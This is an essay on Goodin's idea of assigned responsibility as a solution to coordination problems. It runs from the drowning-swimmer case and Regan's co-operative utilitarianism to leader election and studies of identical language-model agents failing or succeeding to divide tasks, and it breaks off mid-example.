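# Assigned responsibility as a coordination device among fully informed agents

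## Goodin's drowning swimmer and the idea of assigned responsibility

Assigned responsibility is an account of where special duties come from, such as the duties that doctors have to their patients and parents have to their children. On this account, everyone shares a duty to see that the sick get treatment and children come to no harm, and a community carries out this duty by making particular people responsible for particular parts of it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the account its name and its central example, a rescue at a beach, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988).

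Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer struggle. Nobody is conspicuously closer or a stronger swimmer than the rest, and nobody is related to the person drowning. If they all swim out at once, they will get in each other's way, and Goodin thinks the likely result is several drownings instead of one. If there is a lifeguard, however, the duty to attempt the rescue falls on her, and everyone else does better to give her room.

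Goodin compares this with a simpler case, in which only one person can save the swimmer. Suppose there is a general rule that you must save a drowning person if you alone can do so. On an otherwise empty beach, the rule and the facts together identify the rescuer, and nobody has to decide who it should be. On the crowded beach, that rule strictly applies to no one, because more than one person could save the swimmer, while a broader rule ("save people who are drowning") applies to all of them equally. Goodin describes the lone rescuer as picked out "naturalistically" and the lifeguard as picked out "socially".

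### Special duties as shares of a general duty

A general duty is one people have towards everyone, such as the duty to save a drowning person. A special duty is one a particular agent has towards particular people, such as a doctor's duty to her patients. Common-sense morality gives special duties independent weight. In *The Possibility of Special Duties*, Pettit and Goodin (1986) describe them as duties that an agent has because of who it is, how it is linked to others or what it has done, so they bind no one else.

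The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts two cases. If I know that someone has poisoned the drink of the stranger next to me, I must warn her, but sitting there and knowing about the poison only put me in a position to do what anyone in my place would have to do. If I have promised a friend to remind her that she gave up alcohol for Lent, the promise is part of the reason I have the obligation at all.

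Goodin models nearly all special duties on the poisoned drink. He calls them "distributed general duties", which take all their moral force from general duties. The lifeguard's duty to the swimmer is everybody's duty, which the community has assigned to her. He accepts that general considerations can therefore sometimes override a special duty, at least at the margins or in unusual circumstances, and he uses this to argue that duties to fellow citizens are less special than people suppose.

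Goodin adds that general duties give a special duty its force but do not always determine who should carry it out. When they don't, a further "responsibility principle" has to settle the matter, and he describes such principles as independent of the general duty and often largely arbitrary. This matters for coordination because a community could agree completely about what would be good for the swimmer and still need a way to decide who goes in.

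Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論* (the title means "Robert Goodin's utilitarian theory of responsibility"), quotes a compact version of the argument from the legal philosopher Hirohide Takikawa:

1. Everyone is responsible for solving some problem.
2. Dividing up the responsibility and assigning the parts is an effective way to solve it efficiently.
3. Therefore some people bear special responsibilities, which the assignment gives them.

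The argument depends mostly on the second step. If dividing a task did not help, the first step would not justify giving anyone a special duty. The reasons why dividing helps also determine how far that duty extends.

The 1988 article draws on the paper with Pettit and on Goodin's earlier book *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), which argues that responsibilities arise because some people are vulnerable to what others do, whether or not anyone has promised them anything. In a passage from the book quoted in the blog essay *Parental Responsibility*, Goodin argues that because children are vulnerable, somebody must be responsible for looking after them, but that society determines who and could choose people other than the biological parents, its usual choice.

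Vulnerability explains why anyone has a duty to the child or the swimmer, but it is less useful for determining who should act. According to Murakami, the 1985 book gives the responsibility to whoever is best able to help when several people could make a rescue. That would identify the rescuer on many real beaches, but in the 1988 case nobody stands out as best able, so the appointment of a lifeguard determines who should act.

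Takikawa has complained that Goodin never properly explained how the two accounts fit together, since an agent can be assigned responsibility for someone who is not vulnerable to that agent, and someone can be vulnerable to an agent that has no assignment. Murakami answers with a 1998 essay in which Goodin derives special duties both from voluntary undertakings and from vulnerability, and holds that utilitarianism (the view that the right policy is the one that does the most good for everyone concerned) can accommodate both. The complaint has some force in general, but it matters little in the beach case, where the swimmer is vulnerable to everybody and the appointment determines which of them acts.

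### What the lifeguard's appointment does

A town will presumably choose a strong swimmer as its lifeguard. Goodin insists, however, that her responsibility comes entirely from the fact that the town appointed her and not from the facts that made her a good choice. An onlooker who happens to swim a little faster does not thereby acquire her job. If she turns out to be incompetent, the town can withdraw her commission and appoint someone else, but that is a decision for another occasion and another forum. While the rescue is going on, he thinks it almost always better to let her get on with it, with an exception for clear and gross incompetence. (What the others must do if she fails is a matter of back-up responsibility, which he treats separately.)

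An assignment is a publicly known rule or decision that makes one agent responsible for a task or a person. The lifeguard has a standing assignment, meaning one that the town made before anybody needed rescuing. The assignment must be publicly known because an appointment that nobody else on the beach had heard of would give the lifeguard a duty without stopping others from attempting the rescue too.

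### Four reasons for dividing responsibility

Goodin lists three reasons why people often do better at a shared task when they divide it. One is specialisation. Another is that doing a job well can take a great deal of knowledge about each case, and people can only absorb so much about many cases at once. The third is that some processes presuppose that each person has a particular advocate or champion, as the adversarial system does in law and, he thinks, psychological development does in children. His examples are a hospital in which every doctor gives an equal sliver of time to every patient, and a defendant who has a different lawyer at each court date. He concedes that some doctors and lawyers are better than others, "but any one is better than all at once".

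These reasons depend to different degrees on human limitations. The one about information would disappear for agents who could know everything about every case. Specialisation would survive in part, because a surgeon has trained hands as well as medical knowledge. The need for a champion seems to depend on missing information in some cases but not others. Opposing lawyers are useful partly because they bring out facts the court lacks, but a small child's need for a particular carer does not seem to come from anybody's lack of information.

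The beach case supplies a reason missing from the list: helpers interfere with each other. Any of several hundred people could make the rescue, and it lasts only a few minutes, so the rescuer needs neither special skill nor long acquaintance with the swimmer. In a footnote, Goodin discusses why towns put lifeguards on crowded beaches but not on empty ones. The standard explanation is that lifeguards are scarce and more people get into trouble where more people swim. Goodin accepts this and adds that a crowded beach has more need of an "obvious" rescuer, to stop uncoordinated helpers from harming each other. On this reasoning, appointing a rescuer is more necessary when there are more willing and able people than the rescue requires.

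Goodin took the point further in a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) that examines the excuse "it's not my job". When two people attempt the same good deed, one effort may make the other superfluous, or the two may defeat each other. When nobody has been given the job, each person can truthfully say that it is not hers. Goodin regards these as coordination problems and concludes that the group as a whole has a duty to see that the job gets done, which includes setting up a scheme if none exists. He does not claim that the scheme must be a formal assignment. Coordination can also emerge from people's dealings with each other, or from a solution that strikes everyone as the obvious one.

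Assignment can prevent three distinct failures:

- Duplication: two neighbours each collect the same prescription for a housebound friend, and one of the trips is wasted.
- Neglect: a clerical error leaves a new hospital patient off every doctor's list, and each doctor supposes that a colleague is treating him. (The clerical error is Goodin's own example.)
- Clashing interventions: two doctors each prescribe a drug that is safe alone, and the combination makes the patient worse.

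The crowd on the beach risks a clash if everyone goes in, and neglect if everyone holds back for fear of a clash. Duplication is usually less harmful than either, and is sometimes worth accepting as insurance. In the water, though, duplication tends to turn into a clash because an unneeded second rescuer can collide with the first.

### Coordination problems and equilibria

In a coordination problem, what each agent should do depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would work. An everyday example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Driving on the left works well if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. The danger is that a driver chooses one side while oncoming drivers choose the other.

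Each of the two workable arrangements is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own action. Where everyone keeps left, a driver who switches to the right on her own will cause a crash. An equilibrium need not be the best arrangement available. If driving on the right were slightly safer, a country where everyone kept left would still be in equilibrium, because no driver could bring about the change alone.

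The beach case has the same structure. Suppose two onlookers, Ann and Ben, care only about getting everybody out of the water alive, and that one rescuer is enough and a second would get in the way.

| | Ben swims | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swims** | They collide, and more people may drown | Ann saves the swimmer |
| **Ann stays** | Ben saves the swimmer | The swimmer drowns |

There are two equilibria, one in which Ann goes alone and one in which Ben does. Either of them would improve matters by turning back if both are swimming, or by going in if both are on the sand. With *n* equally well-placed onlookers, there are *n* such good equilibria to choose among, one for each possible rescuer.

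Coordination is harder on the beach than on the road in one respect. Drivers succeed by all doing the same thing, so a single instruction ("keep left") works for everyone, but the onlookers succeed only if one of them acts differently from the rest. A useful rule for the beach therefore has to single out one person, which an appointment does directly.

### Extending the case to fully informed agents

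Goodin's onlookers are ordinary bathers, and his statement that nobody is *conspicuously* closer or stronger leaves room for differences that they cannot see. Supposing that they are fully informed adds an assumption he did not make, and it raises the question of whether assigning responsibility would still have a point. Assignment would no longer be needed to supply information. Interference is the more interesting reason for assignment because it does not appear to depend on anyone being ignorant, lazy or selfish.

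Unlimited knowledge here means that agents know every relevant fact. On the beach, they would know the strength of the current, the distance to the swimmer, the stamina of every onlooker, and what would happen under each possible combination of people going in and staying out. This does not include knowing which combination will occur, which would be a much stronger assumption. If Ben knew that Ann was about to dive in, he would have no problem left to solve. But Ann may still be making up her mind, and her decision may depend on what she expects Ben to do.

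The extension also requires a slightly stricter version of the case, in which at least two people really are equally well placed, because fully informed onlookers would notice if one of them were half a metre closer.

The onlookers could also be AI agents. An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, for instance by running programs or sending messages, without a person directing each step. Several AI agents working on the same task can get in each other's way much as swimmers do. Many agents, human or artificial, act on behalf of a person or organisation, called their principal. A lawyer's principal is her client, and an AI agent's principal may be the user or company that gave it the task. Agents with different principals may pursue different outcomes, whereas everyone on Goodin's beach wants the same one.

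Some evidence suggests that Goodin would resist the extension. In the opening chapter of the 1995 book, he bases his case for public rules on the limits of human reason. He writes that anyone with perfect information could reproduce anyone else's calculation of what would do the most good. Real people each have different information, so they cannot predict one another with any certainty, and they coordinate better by following known rules. Taken at face value, this suggests that fully informed helpers would not need a lifeguard. But the calculation he has in mind ranks actions by how much good they do, and on the beach it gives a rescue by Ann the same score as a rescue by Ben.

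## Why knowing all the facts does not settle who should act

To illustrate the tie between Ann and Ben, suppose a rescue by either one alone is worth 10. If both go in, the swimmer still has a slim chance, so that outcome is worth 2. If neither goes in, the outcome is worth 0.

| | Ben swims | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swims** | 2 | 10 |
| **Ann stays** | 10 | 0 |

Each cell holds a single number because Ann and Ben want the same thing. Suppose that they must decide at the same moment, without seeing what the other does, and that the table is common knowledge between them. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.)

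Even with a shared goal and the full table, each of them knows only to swim if the other stays and to stay if the other swims. Both equilibria are worth 10, so their values give no reason to prefer either one.

Knowing more about the sea or the swimmer will not settle which of the two possible rescuers should act. A fact about the current or Ann's stamina could settle it only if it made a rescue by one of them better than a rescue by the other, and the case supposes that they are equally well placed.

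Many facts distinguish Ann from Ben without affecting the swimmer's chances. Ann's name comes first alphabetically, and Ben may be older or taller. A fact like this could break the tie if both expected to rely on it. But agents who know everything know a vast number of such facts, some favoring Ann and some favoring Ben, so knowing more of them may not help.

If Ann and Ben each have no idea what the other will do, and so treat the other's two choices as equally likely, they will both swim and end up with 2. For each of them, swimming has an expected value of 6 (the average of 2 and 10), while staying has an expected value of 5 (the average of 10 and 0).

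The same problem appears on a larger scale in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980), a book about what moral theories require of individuals and of groups. In one of its examples, people have 1,000 occasions a year on which it would be convenient to walk across a lawn. The grass can tolerate a little of this, and the best total is 100 crossings. The facts determine how many crossings there should be but not which ones, because every way of choosing 100 of the 1,000 occasions is equally good, and the number of ways is 140 digits long.

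### Two agents who each do their best and fall short

In the rescue table, if Ann and Ben each do what is in fact best given the other's choice, exactly one of them attempts the rescue and the swimmer lives. Regan's central example does not guarantee a good outcome in this way. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
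|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the total is 6. If either Whiff or Poof had pushed alone, it would have been 0. Each has therefore done the best thing available given what the other did, but the total is 4 less than they could have achieved together.

The target of the example is act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Regan interprets this objectively, so that what matters is what would really happen and not what the agents believe. The shortfall therefore does not depend on anybody's ignorance. Whiff and Poof could know the whole table, and each other's choices too, and both would still be acting rightly by this standard when they end up with 6. He credits Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical example in a 1965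 article, *Rule-Utilitarianism: Merely an Illusory Alternative?*

When a group produces the best outcome it can, every member is doing the best she can given what the others do. Otherwise, some member could improve the outcome by changing only her own act. But a group can still fall short of its best outcome when every member is doing the best she can given what the others do.

Most people will feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously push their buttons. J. L. Mackie, defending act-utilitarianism, argued that two rational and well-meaning agents who knew the consequences, and knew this about each other, would act as if they had agreed on the best combination. Regan does not deny that pushing is obvious, but he points out that act-utilitarianism does not make it so. If Poof does not find it obvious and leaves his button alone, the right act for Whiff is to leave his alone too.

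Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, accepts the reasoning about the buttons but draws a milder conclusion. When neither agent pushes, he says, each has acted rightly although the two together have acted wrongly. He sees nothing incoherent in this, since people who are each weak can be strong together. He thinks the case presents no problem in practice, because each agent should predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, and then do the same. Even if Whiff thought Poof equally likely to push or not, pushing would have an expected value of 5 and not pushing only 3.

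Parfit is surely right about two sensible people with two buttons, but his prediction depends on there being a single best outcome for both to aim at. He concedes that when two outcomes tie for best and nothing else distinguishes them, it will be "mere luck" if the agents coordinate. The rescue is such a case, so his reply does not resolve it.

Relying on what is obvious also works less well as the number of agents grows. The philosopher Gerald Barnes imagined a people living under a dictator. In Regan's version there are 1,000 of them, a rising by 500 would succeed, and a smaller one would end with the rebels' execution. If nobody moves, nobody could have done any good by moving alone. The philosopher Jan Narveson replied that someone should start things off by dashing through the streets with a gun. Regan grants that everyone wants to do the most good, understands the consequences, knows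 these things about everyone else, and so on without limit. It still does not follow that one person's example would bring out 499 others, and unless it would, each person does right to stay at home.

### Hodgson's challenge and Lewis's reply

D. H. Hodgson had already made a more extreme claim in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that perfect act-utilitarians who knew this about each other could not use truth-telling or promises at all. The book also contains a two-person game of the same kind as the buttons, with one good equilibrium and one better one. Sugden notes that Michael Bacharach later named it "Hi-Lo".

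Hodgson's argument about truth-telling runs roughly as follows. Ann will tell Ben the truth only if doing so has the best consequences. It has good consequences only if Ben acts on what she says, and he will act on it only if he expects it to be true. But he can expect that only if he has worked out that telling the truth is her best choice, which depends on whether he will believe her. The reasoning is circular, and however well they know each other's motives, they have no starting point for it.

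The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), drawing on his theory of convention. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behavior in a recurring situation that each person follows because she expects the others to follow it and prefers to conform if they do. If Ann and Ben live among people who have generally told the truth, they know this as well as each other's motives, and it gives Ben the reason to expect the truth from Ann that Hodgson could not find. Act-utilitarianism does not forbid him to use this knowledge. The content of a convention can be arbitrary. Lewis observed that people who were systematically untruthful in English would in effect be speaking truthfully in another language with the same grammar and the opposite meanings.

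Regan thinks replies of this sort refute Hodgson, because they show that perfect act-utilitarians can coordinate. But the replies do not show that such agents will coordinate. If people generally ignore their promises, one person who keeps hers achieves nothing, and everyone can go on ignoring promises without acting wrongly.

A convention also depends on a shared history. People who had seen many rescues on the same beach might have a custom that whoever is nearest the flagpole goes in, and this could work as well as appointing someone. Strangers facing their first rescue would have no such custom.

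### Salience as an unofficial assignment

People often coordinate even without a history. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling explained that they look for an option that stands out, and each chooses it because she expects the others to notice it too. Writers on the subject call such an option salient.

Regan borrows the idea and illustrates it with two people who must each write down "heads" or "tails" and succeed only if the words match. Most pairs will succeed by writing "heads", although "tails" would work just as well. He also imagines pairs of baseball fans trying to name the same player from a list of Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax. They will say Koufax, because he was a pitcher and the other two were hitters, whereas a fan naming a player for no particular reason might say any of the three.

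On the beach, Ann might be standing on the lifeguard's empty platform, or she might have made last week's rescue. Neither fact makes her a better swimmer today, but either could lead everyone to expect her to go. Her salience then works as an unofficial assignment. Last week's rescue is a useful cue because it helps people in otherwise identical positions act differently. If Ann swam and Ben stayed last time, each can do the same again.

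Goodin allowed for solutions that rely on a shared cue when he said that coordination need not come from a formal scheme. They are less reliable than appointing someone, though. A cue works only if everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it, and Regan doubts that anyone can give a general theory of which features will serve as cues.

The outcome that stands out may also not be the best one. Parfit describes a rescue mission in which two people must choose independently among three actions, A, B and C. If both choose A, they save nine lives. If both choose B, or both choose C, they save ten. If they choose differently, they save nobody. Because B and C are equally good, A stands out as the obvious choice. If both choose it, one person dies whom they could have saved, even though they know everything about the mission. If somebody had told them both beforehand to choose B, they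 would have saved all ten.

### Whether unlimited knowledge includes the others' choices

One objection is that if Ann's knowledge is really unlimited, she knows what Ben will do and can respond to it, so no coordination problem remains.

The objection is correct when Ben's choice does not depend on Ann's. If Ben always dives in, Ann knows this and stays on the sand. She can do the same if he moves first and she has time to watch him. Foreknowledge even guarantees a good result in the rescue table if both of them have it. If each correctly foresees the other's choice and responds in the best way, they must end up in one of the two equilibria, each worth 10.

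In the original case, however, Ann's and Ben's choices depend on each other. Each will stay if they foresee that the other will swim, and swim if they foresee that the other will stay. Suppose both foresee that Ann will swim. She swims, he stays, and both predictions are correct. If both had foreseen that Ben would swim, those predictions would have been correct too. Perfect foresight rules out both of them swimming or both staying, but it does not explain why one swims rather than the other. Something else must explain that, such as a habit, a cue or an appointment, which the agents may know about in advance. If Ann will swim because the town made her the lifeguard, the fact that everyone can foresee it does not show that the town doesn't need a lifeguard.

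With the buttons, foresight does not even guarantee a good result. Whiff correctly foresees that Poof will not push, so he does not push either. Poof foresees this and leaves his own button alone. Each predicts correctly and responds as well as he can to the other, yet the pair gets 6. Regan points out that if neither happened to push the first time they faced the buttons, each has some evidence that the other will not push the second time. To get 10 they would both have to push, and the better each can predict that the other will not, the more reason he has not to push.

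In a more ambitious version of the objection, Whiff reasons about both of his options. If he pushes, Poof, who always does what is best, will push too, and they will get 10. If he does not push, Poof will not push, and they will get 6. So Whiff should push.

Regan's answer is that this confuses two assumptions about Poof. It is one thing to assume that Poof does what is best given what Whiff actually does. It is much stronger to assume that Poof *would* do what was best whatever Whiff did, and Whiff's reasoning needs the stronger assumption. That comes close to giving him control over what Poof does. If the assumption holds for both of them, then each one's act determines the other's and also depends on it, although they act without communicating. Regan finds this too paradoxical to rely on, and it is at least not something that follows from knowing all the facts. (Agents who reason in exactly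 the same way are a special case, because each may be able to treat its own choice as evidence of the other's.)

### Co-operating without an assignment

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, is in effect an attempt to get agents to coordinate without anybody handing out tasks. Each agent should co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating, to produce the best outcome possible given what everyone else does. He sketches the method in five steps:

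1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort.
2. Work out who else is willing and able to do theirs.
3. Work out how the remaining people will behave.
4. Find the best combination of acts for the co-operators, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in it.

Following these steps, Whiff and Poof recognise each other as co-operators, see that the best combination is for both to push, and push. If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff finds he has nobody to co-operate with, so he leaves his button alone and they get 6, the most he can achieve by himself.

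Regan calls co-operative utilitarianism adaptable because the people who succeed in following it, however many there are, produce the best results they can as a group. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only requires people to perform the right acts, regardless of how they decide on them. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both selfish and both leave their buttons alone. Under co-operative utilitarianism, each should leave the button alone, given the other's selfishness. Both therefore perform the right act, but they still miss the best outcome because neither was willing to co-operate.

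The theory requires the agents to know about each other as well as the situation. Whiff must know that Poof is willing to cooperate and understands the situation, and Poof must know the same about Whiff. Each must also know that the other knows this, and so on. If Poof wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish, he will hold back even if he means well and understands the buttons. Regan thinks it is enough for the agents to share the first few levels of this knowledge and have no false beliefs at the higher levels, so nobody has to hold infinitely many beliefs.

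Whiff needs to know that Poof will carry out the best plan as Poof sees it, and he needs to check that Poof has worked out the plan correctly. He does not need to start by predicting whether Poof will push. Knowing that Poof will follow a correct plan is more useful here than foreknowledge of his act, because it leads them to 10, where correct predictions could have left them at 6. In rare cases Whiff cannot get this knowledge. If trusting Poof would make Poof unwilling to carry out the plan, and distrusting him would make him willing, then Whiff will be wrong whatever he believes.

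Poof might make a mistake about who is co-operating, so Whiff has to check for that. Poof might also make a mistake in his own checking, so Whiff may have to check again. In the full version of the theory, the co-operators repeat these checks, dropping anyone who has made an error, until they all stop at the same round. Whether Whiff should stop depends on whether Poof is stopping, so the procedure still contains a small coordination problem. Regan admits that the theory cannot completely explain how they manage to stop together.

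Parfit considers the theory a partial failure because it is extremely complicated. He would replace it with a single sentence: *we* act rightly only if we produce the best outcome we could have produced together. He accepts that this sentence does not specify how to achieve that outcome.

The beach case is harder for co-operators than the buttons case because Ann and Ben will find two best combinations at the fourth step instead of one, even if each is certain that the other is willing, well informed and reliable. Regan's solution, in theory, is for each of them to pick one tentatively, check whether the other has picked the same one, and start again if not. He grants that this is hopelessly impractical in most cases, and it would be poorly suited to a rescue that lasts a few minutes.

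In practice, he recommends looking for cues, choosing at random in suitable proportions, or settling for a lesser outcome that stands out. Settling can be sensible if agents lose little by acting alike. In one of his examples, two agents get 4 if they act differently and 3 if they both take the safer option, and without a cue they do better to settle for 3. But Ann and Ben get only 2 if they both swim and nothing if they both stay. To be sure of a clean rescue, they need some difference between them that both will act on, such as Ann's rescue last week or her appointment as lifeguard.

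## Agents that reason alike and cannot tell themselves apart

Ann and Ben have different names and histories that a habit or an appointment can rely on, but two copies of an AI model may have no such differences. If the copies start from the same prompt, receive the same information and reason in the same way, they will reach the same decision, so either both swim or both stay. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a paper on how anonymous devices can settle into different roles, gives copies of one model started from the same prompt as an example of this problem.

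Copies have an advantage when they need to match. With Whiff and Poof's buttons, both copies push, because each can reason that the other will do whatever it does, and the pair gets 10 if both push and 6 if neither does. On the beach, the same reasoning leaves a choice between two rescuers, worth 2, and none, worth 0, so both copies swim. They cannot reach either outcome worth 10, in which only one swims, even though both know what those outcomes are.

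### Why identical agents cannot choose a leader

Computer scientists call this problem leader election, in which a network of computers has to pick one member to direct the rest. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that computers arranged in a ring cannot do this if they are identical, have no names and run a deterministic program, meaning one that makes no random choices.

Aspnes gives a short proof in *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes. Suppose the computers work in step and all begin in the same state. In the first round, they all send the same message and receive the same message, so they all begin the second round in the same state. The same is true of every later round. If one of them ever declares itself the leader, all the others do so at the same moment. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell Angluin's argument for a ring of four. Computers on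 opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so the ring either ends up with two leaders or never finishes.

The proof holds even if every computer knows the size of the ring and the whole program. They still cannot choose a leader, because they all have the same information. Messages do not help either. If one computer sends "I'll go", the others send the same message at the same time.

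However, a small asymmetry can be enough to avoid the result. Aspnes points out that if computers in a line agree which end is the left, each can count its distance from that end, and no two will get the same number. Two identical robots on a real beach would usually differ in some such way. For instance, one would stand further north, and the robots could use that difference if they shared a rule for acting on it.

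### Leaving the choice to chance

Identical agents can also use randomness, if each has its own source of it. Suppose each of *n* onlookers independently decides to swim to the rescue with probability 1/*n*. This probability maximizes the chance of exactly one rescuer. A higher one would make it more likely that several go, and a lower one would make it more likely that nobody does.

If each of ten onlookers goes with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly one goes is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The chance that nobody goes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that two or more go is about 26%. If each of *n* onlookers goes with probability 1/*n*, the chance that exactly one goes is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls towards 1/*e*, about 37%, as *n* grows.

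| Onlookers | Exactly one goes | Nobody goes | Two or more go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

The average number of rescuers is one in every row, but that is not much comfort to the swimmer.

If everybody knows who the lifeguard is, nobody else goes in, so she is the only rescuer whenever she goes, however large the crowd is. Even a lifeguard who turned up only half the time would result in exactly one rescuer more often than ten onlookers choosing at random. With the values in the rescue table, two identical onlookers do best by each going in with probability 5/9, which is above one half because a collision is slightly better than no attempt. Their expected payoff is then about 5.6, compared with 10 if one of them is appointed.

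Random choice works much better if the agents can try again before anyone enters the water. In Itai and Rodeh's procedure, each of *n* computers volunteers with probability 1/*n*, and all of them learn how many did. A sole volunteer becomes the leader. If there are several, only they draw again, and if there are none, everybody does. In a large group this takes about 2.44 rounds on average. A crowd on the beach could do the same by raising hands, probably in less than a minute. But Aspnes notes that no such method can guarantee a single leader within any fixed time, because everyone's random draws might keep coming out the same.

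### The symmetry trap

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether copies of a language model have this difficulty. In its DivvyBench tasks, two agents running the same model have ten steps to deal with eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. At each step, both agents choose a target at the same time. They cannot exchange messages.

In the Competitive tasks, an agent collects a ball only if the other agent isn't reaching for it too. In the Cooperative tasks, the balls are heavy, and both agents have to reach for a ball together to collect it. The Mixed tasks have four balls of each kind, and a team succeeds only if it collects all eight.

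The Competitive tasks resemble Goodin's beach case. A pair of agents that never collided would finish in four steps and a single agent would need eight, so a pair that takes more than eight steps does worse than one agent working alone.

Yuan and colleagues describe a "symmetry trap" in which agents that reason alike collide on the targets they should divide, and the usual ways of separating them also separate them on the targets they should share. In one attempt to separate the agents, they called one the Leader and the other the Follower. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its output, to zero. In the tabletop version, the pair completed no Competitive episodes, no better than with identical prompts. Each agent was told its title, but nothing connected the title to a particular ball. Both agents reached for the same conspicuous ball, collided, revised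 their choices in the same way and collided again.

They also had agents predict each other's next choice and respond to the prediction. The agents predicted correctly more than 90% of the time in the Cooperative tasks, but only about 30% of the time in the Competitive ones. Seeing the partner's earlier choices did not improve accuracy in the Competitive tasks. If one agent expects its copy to take the red ball and switches to the blue one, its copy may well have reasoned the same way and switched too, which makes the prediction wrong.

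Predicting each other still helped the agents divide the balls. Success in the Competitive tasks was 73% for agents that made predictions and 41% for agents that took the most useful action, since even a wrong prediction can send two agents in different directions. In the Cooperative tasks, the predicting agents did worse, with 87% success against 97%.

Yuan and colleagues got the agents to coordinate by adding a set of instructions, which they call Theory of Scene, to both agents' prompts. Each agent first works out from the scene whether a target needs both of them or only one. It then orders the targets in a way its partner should also choose, such as the order in which the task lists them. Both agents take the first ball in that order if the balls are heavy, and they divide the list by role if the balls are light. Average success across the three kinds of task was 99.6%, compared with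 71.1% for agents that had the same information and predicted each other.

The most useful result for the question about assignment comes from varying the label and the instructions separately. These are the success rates in the Competitive tasks at temperature zero (the top row comes from the tabletop version only):

| | Identical descriptions | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the instructions** | 0% | 0% |
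| **With the instructions** | 0.7% | 100% |

A label did not help the agents without a rule for reading it, and the rule alone helped very little. With the rule, simply calling the agents A0 and A1 was enough for a 92.7% success rate. But in the Cooperative tasks, where the agents only had to agree, pairs with the instructions succeeded every time, with or without a label.

Yuan and colleagues describe their method as coordination without a predefined division of labour. This is true of the individual balls, since nobody decides in advance who gets the red one. But the researchers gave the agents a common rule by writing the instruction to divide the list by role into both prompts. The method also relies on the agents seeing things in the same way. When one agent saw the list in reverse, success in the Mixed tasks fell from 99% to 83%.

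Their case against relying on chance is weaker. They show that two agents choosing among eight balls with the same probabilities will pick different balls at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in four steps, the agents must pick different balls with eight, six, four and two left, which has a chance of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. But the agents have ten steps, so they can pick the same ball six times and still finish. A pair that chose evenly at random among the remaining balls would finish the Competitive tasks within ten steps about 98% of the time.

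The models did not choose evenly among the balls. Pairs with the Theory of Scene instructions, identical descriptions and a temperature of 1 completed only 11% of the Competitive episodes, presumably because their choices clustered on the same few balls. Even a pair choosing evenly at random would do badly on the heavy balls, where both agents need to agree. A rescue also leaves less room for error than a ten-step game, because the first collision may be fatal.

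### Naming a winner

Copies of a model did much better in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026), which simulated teams of two to six robots on a grid. Each robot in a team had to reach a different goal and used its own copy of the same model. The robots ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. When several wanted the same goal, or the same square on the way to one, each copy separately named the robot that should have it. If they all named the same robot, that robot got it and the others went elsewhere or waited. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the simulation picked a robot at random.

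Across seven models and 8,511 conflicts, the share of conflicts in which the copies agreed on the first attempt ranged from 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B. Five of the seven models were above 90%. All the models ran at temperature zero, the setting at which the Leader and the Follower had never cleared the table.

The results are compatible because the two studies gave their agents different questions. An agent in DivvyBench decides which ball it will take and fails if its copy gives the same answer, while a robot in the grid study decides who should take the goal and succeeds if its copy agrees. Asking agents to name one winner turns a problem of choosing differently into a problem of choosing alike, which identical agents find much easier. The copies in DivvyBench were also good at choosing alike, as their record with the heavy balls shows.

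The same change of question would help on the beach. If two identical onlookers each ask "Should I swim?", they will both answer yes or both answer no. If they instead ask "Which of us should swim?" and both answer "Ann", exactly one of them goes in, provided that one of them is Ann and knows it.

The robots had that kind of knowledge. The prompt numbered them and specified which robot each copy was answering for. It also gave their travel distances, which often made one answer better than the other. In Sinishaw and colleagues' example, robot 1 is three steps from the contested goal and five from the alternative, while robot 2 is four steps from the contested goal and eight from the alternative. If robot 1 takes the contested goal, the team needs eight steps to finish. If robot 2 takes it, the team needs five. Both copies can aim at a single best outcome, as Whiff and Poof could with their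 buttons, so this is not a true tie.

Copies of the weaker models sometimes disagreed with each other. Their prompts differed only in which robot each copy was answering for, so that difference presumably changed the answer.

Sinishaw and colleagues also ran every trial with a fixed rule that gave each contested goal to the robot with the lowest number. The rule never produces a disagreement, but with all seven models, teams that used it took between 0.28 and 2.76 steps longer on average, because it ignores the costs and sometimes picks the wrong robot. Agents that know the costs can therefore often do better than a blind assignment when the options differ in value, even if they sometimes disagree. A blind assignment cannot pick the wrong agent when the options tie, as they do for the rescuers on Goodin's beach.

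### A mark and a rule, or a signal

A puzzle from decision theory shows how little the agents need to coordinate. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai imagines that someone has just copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently.

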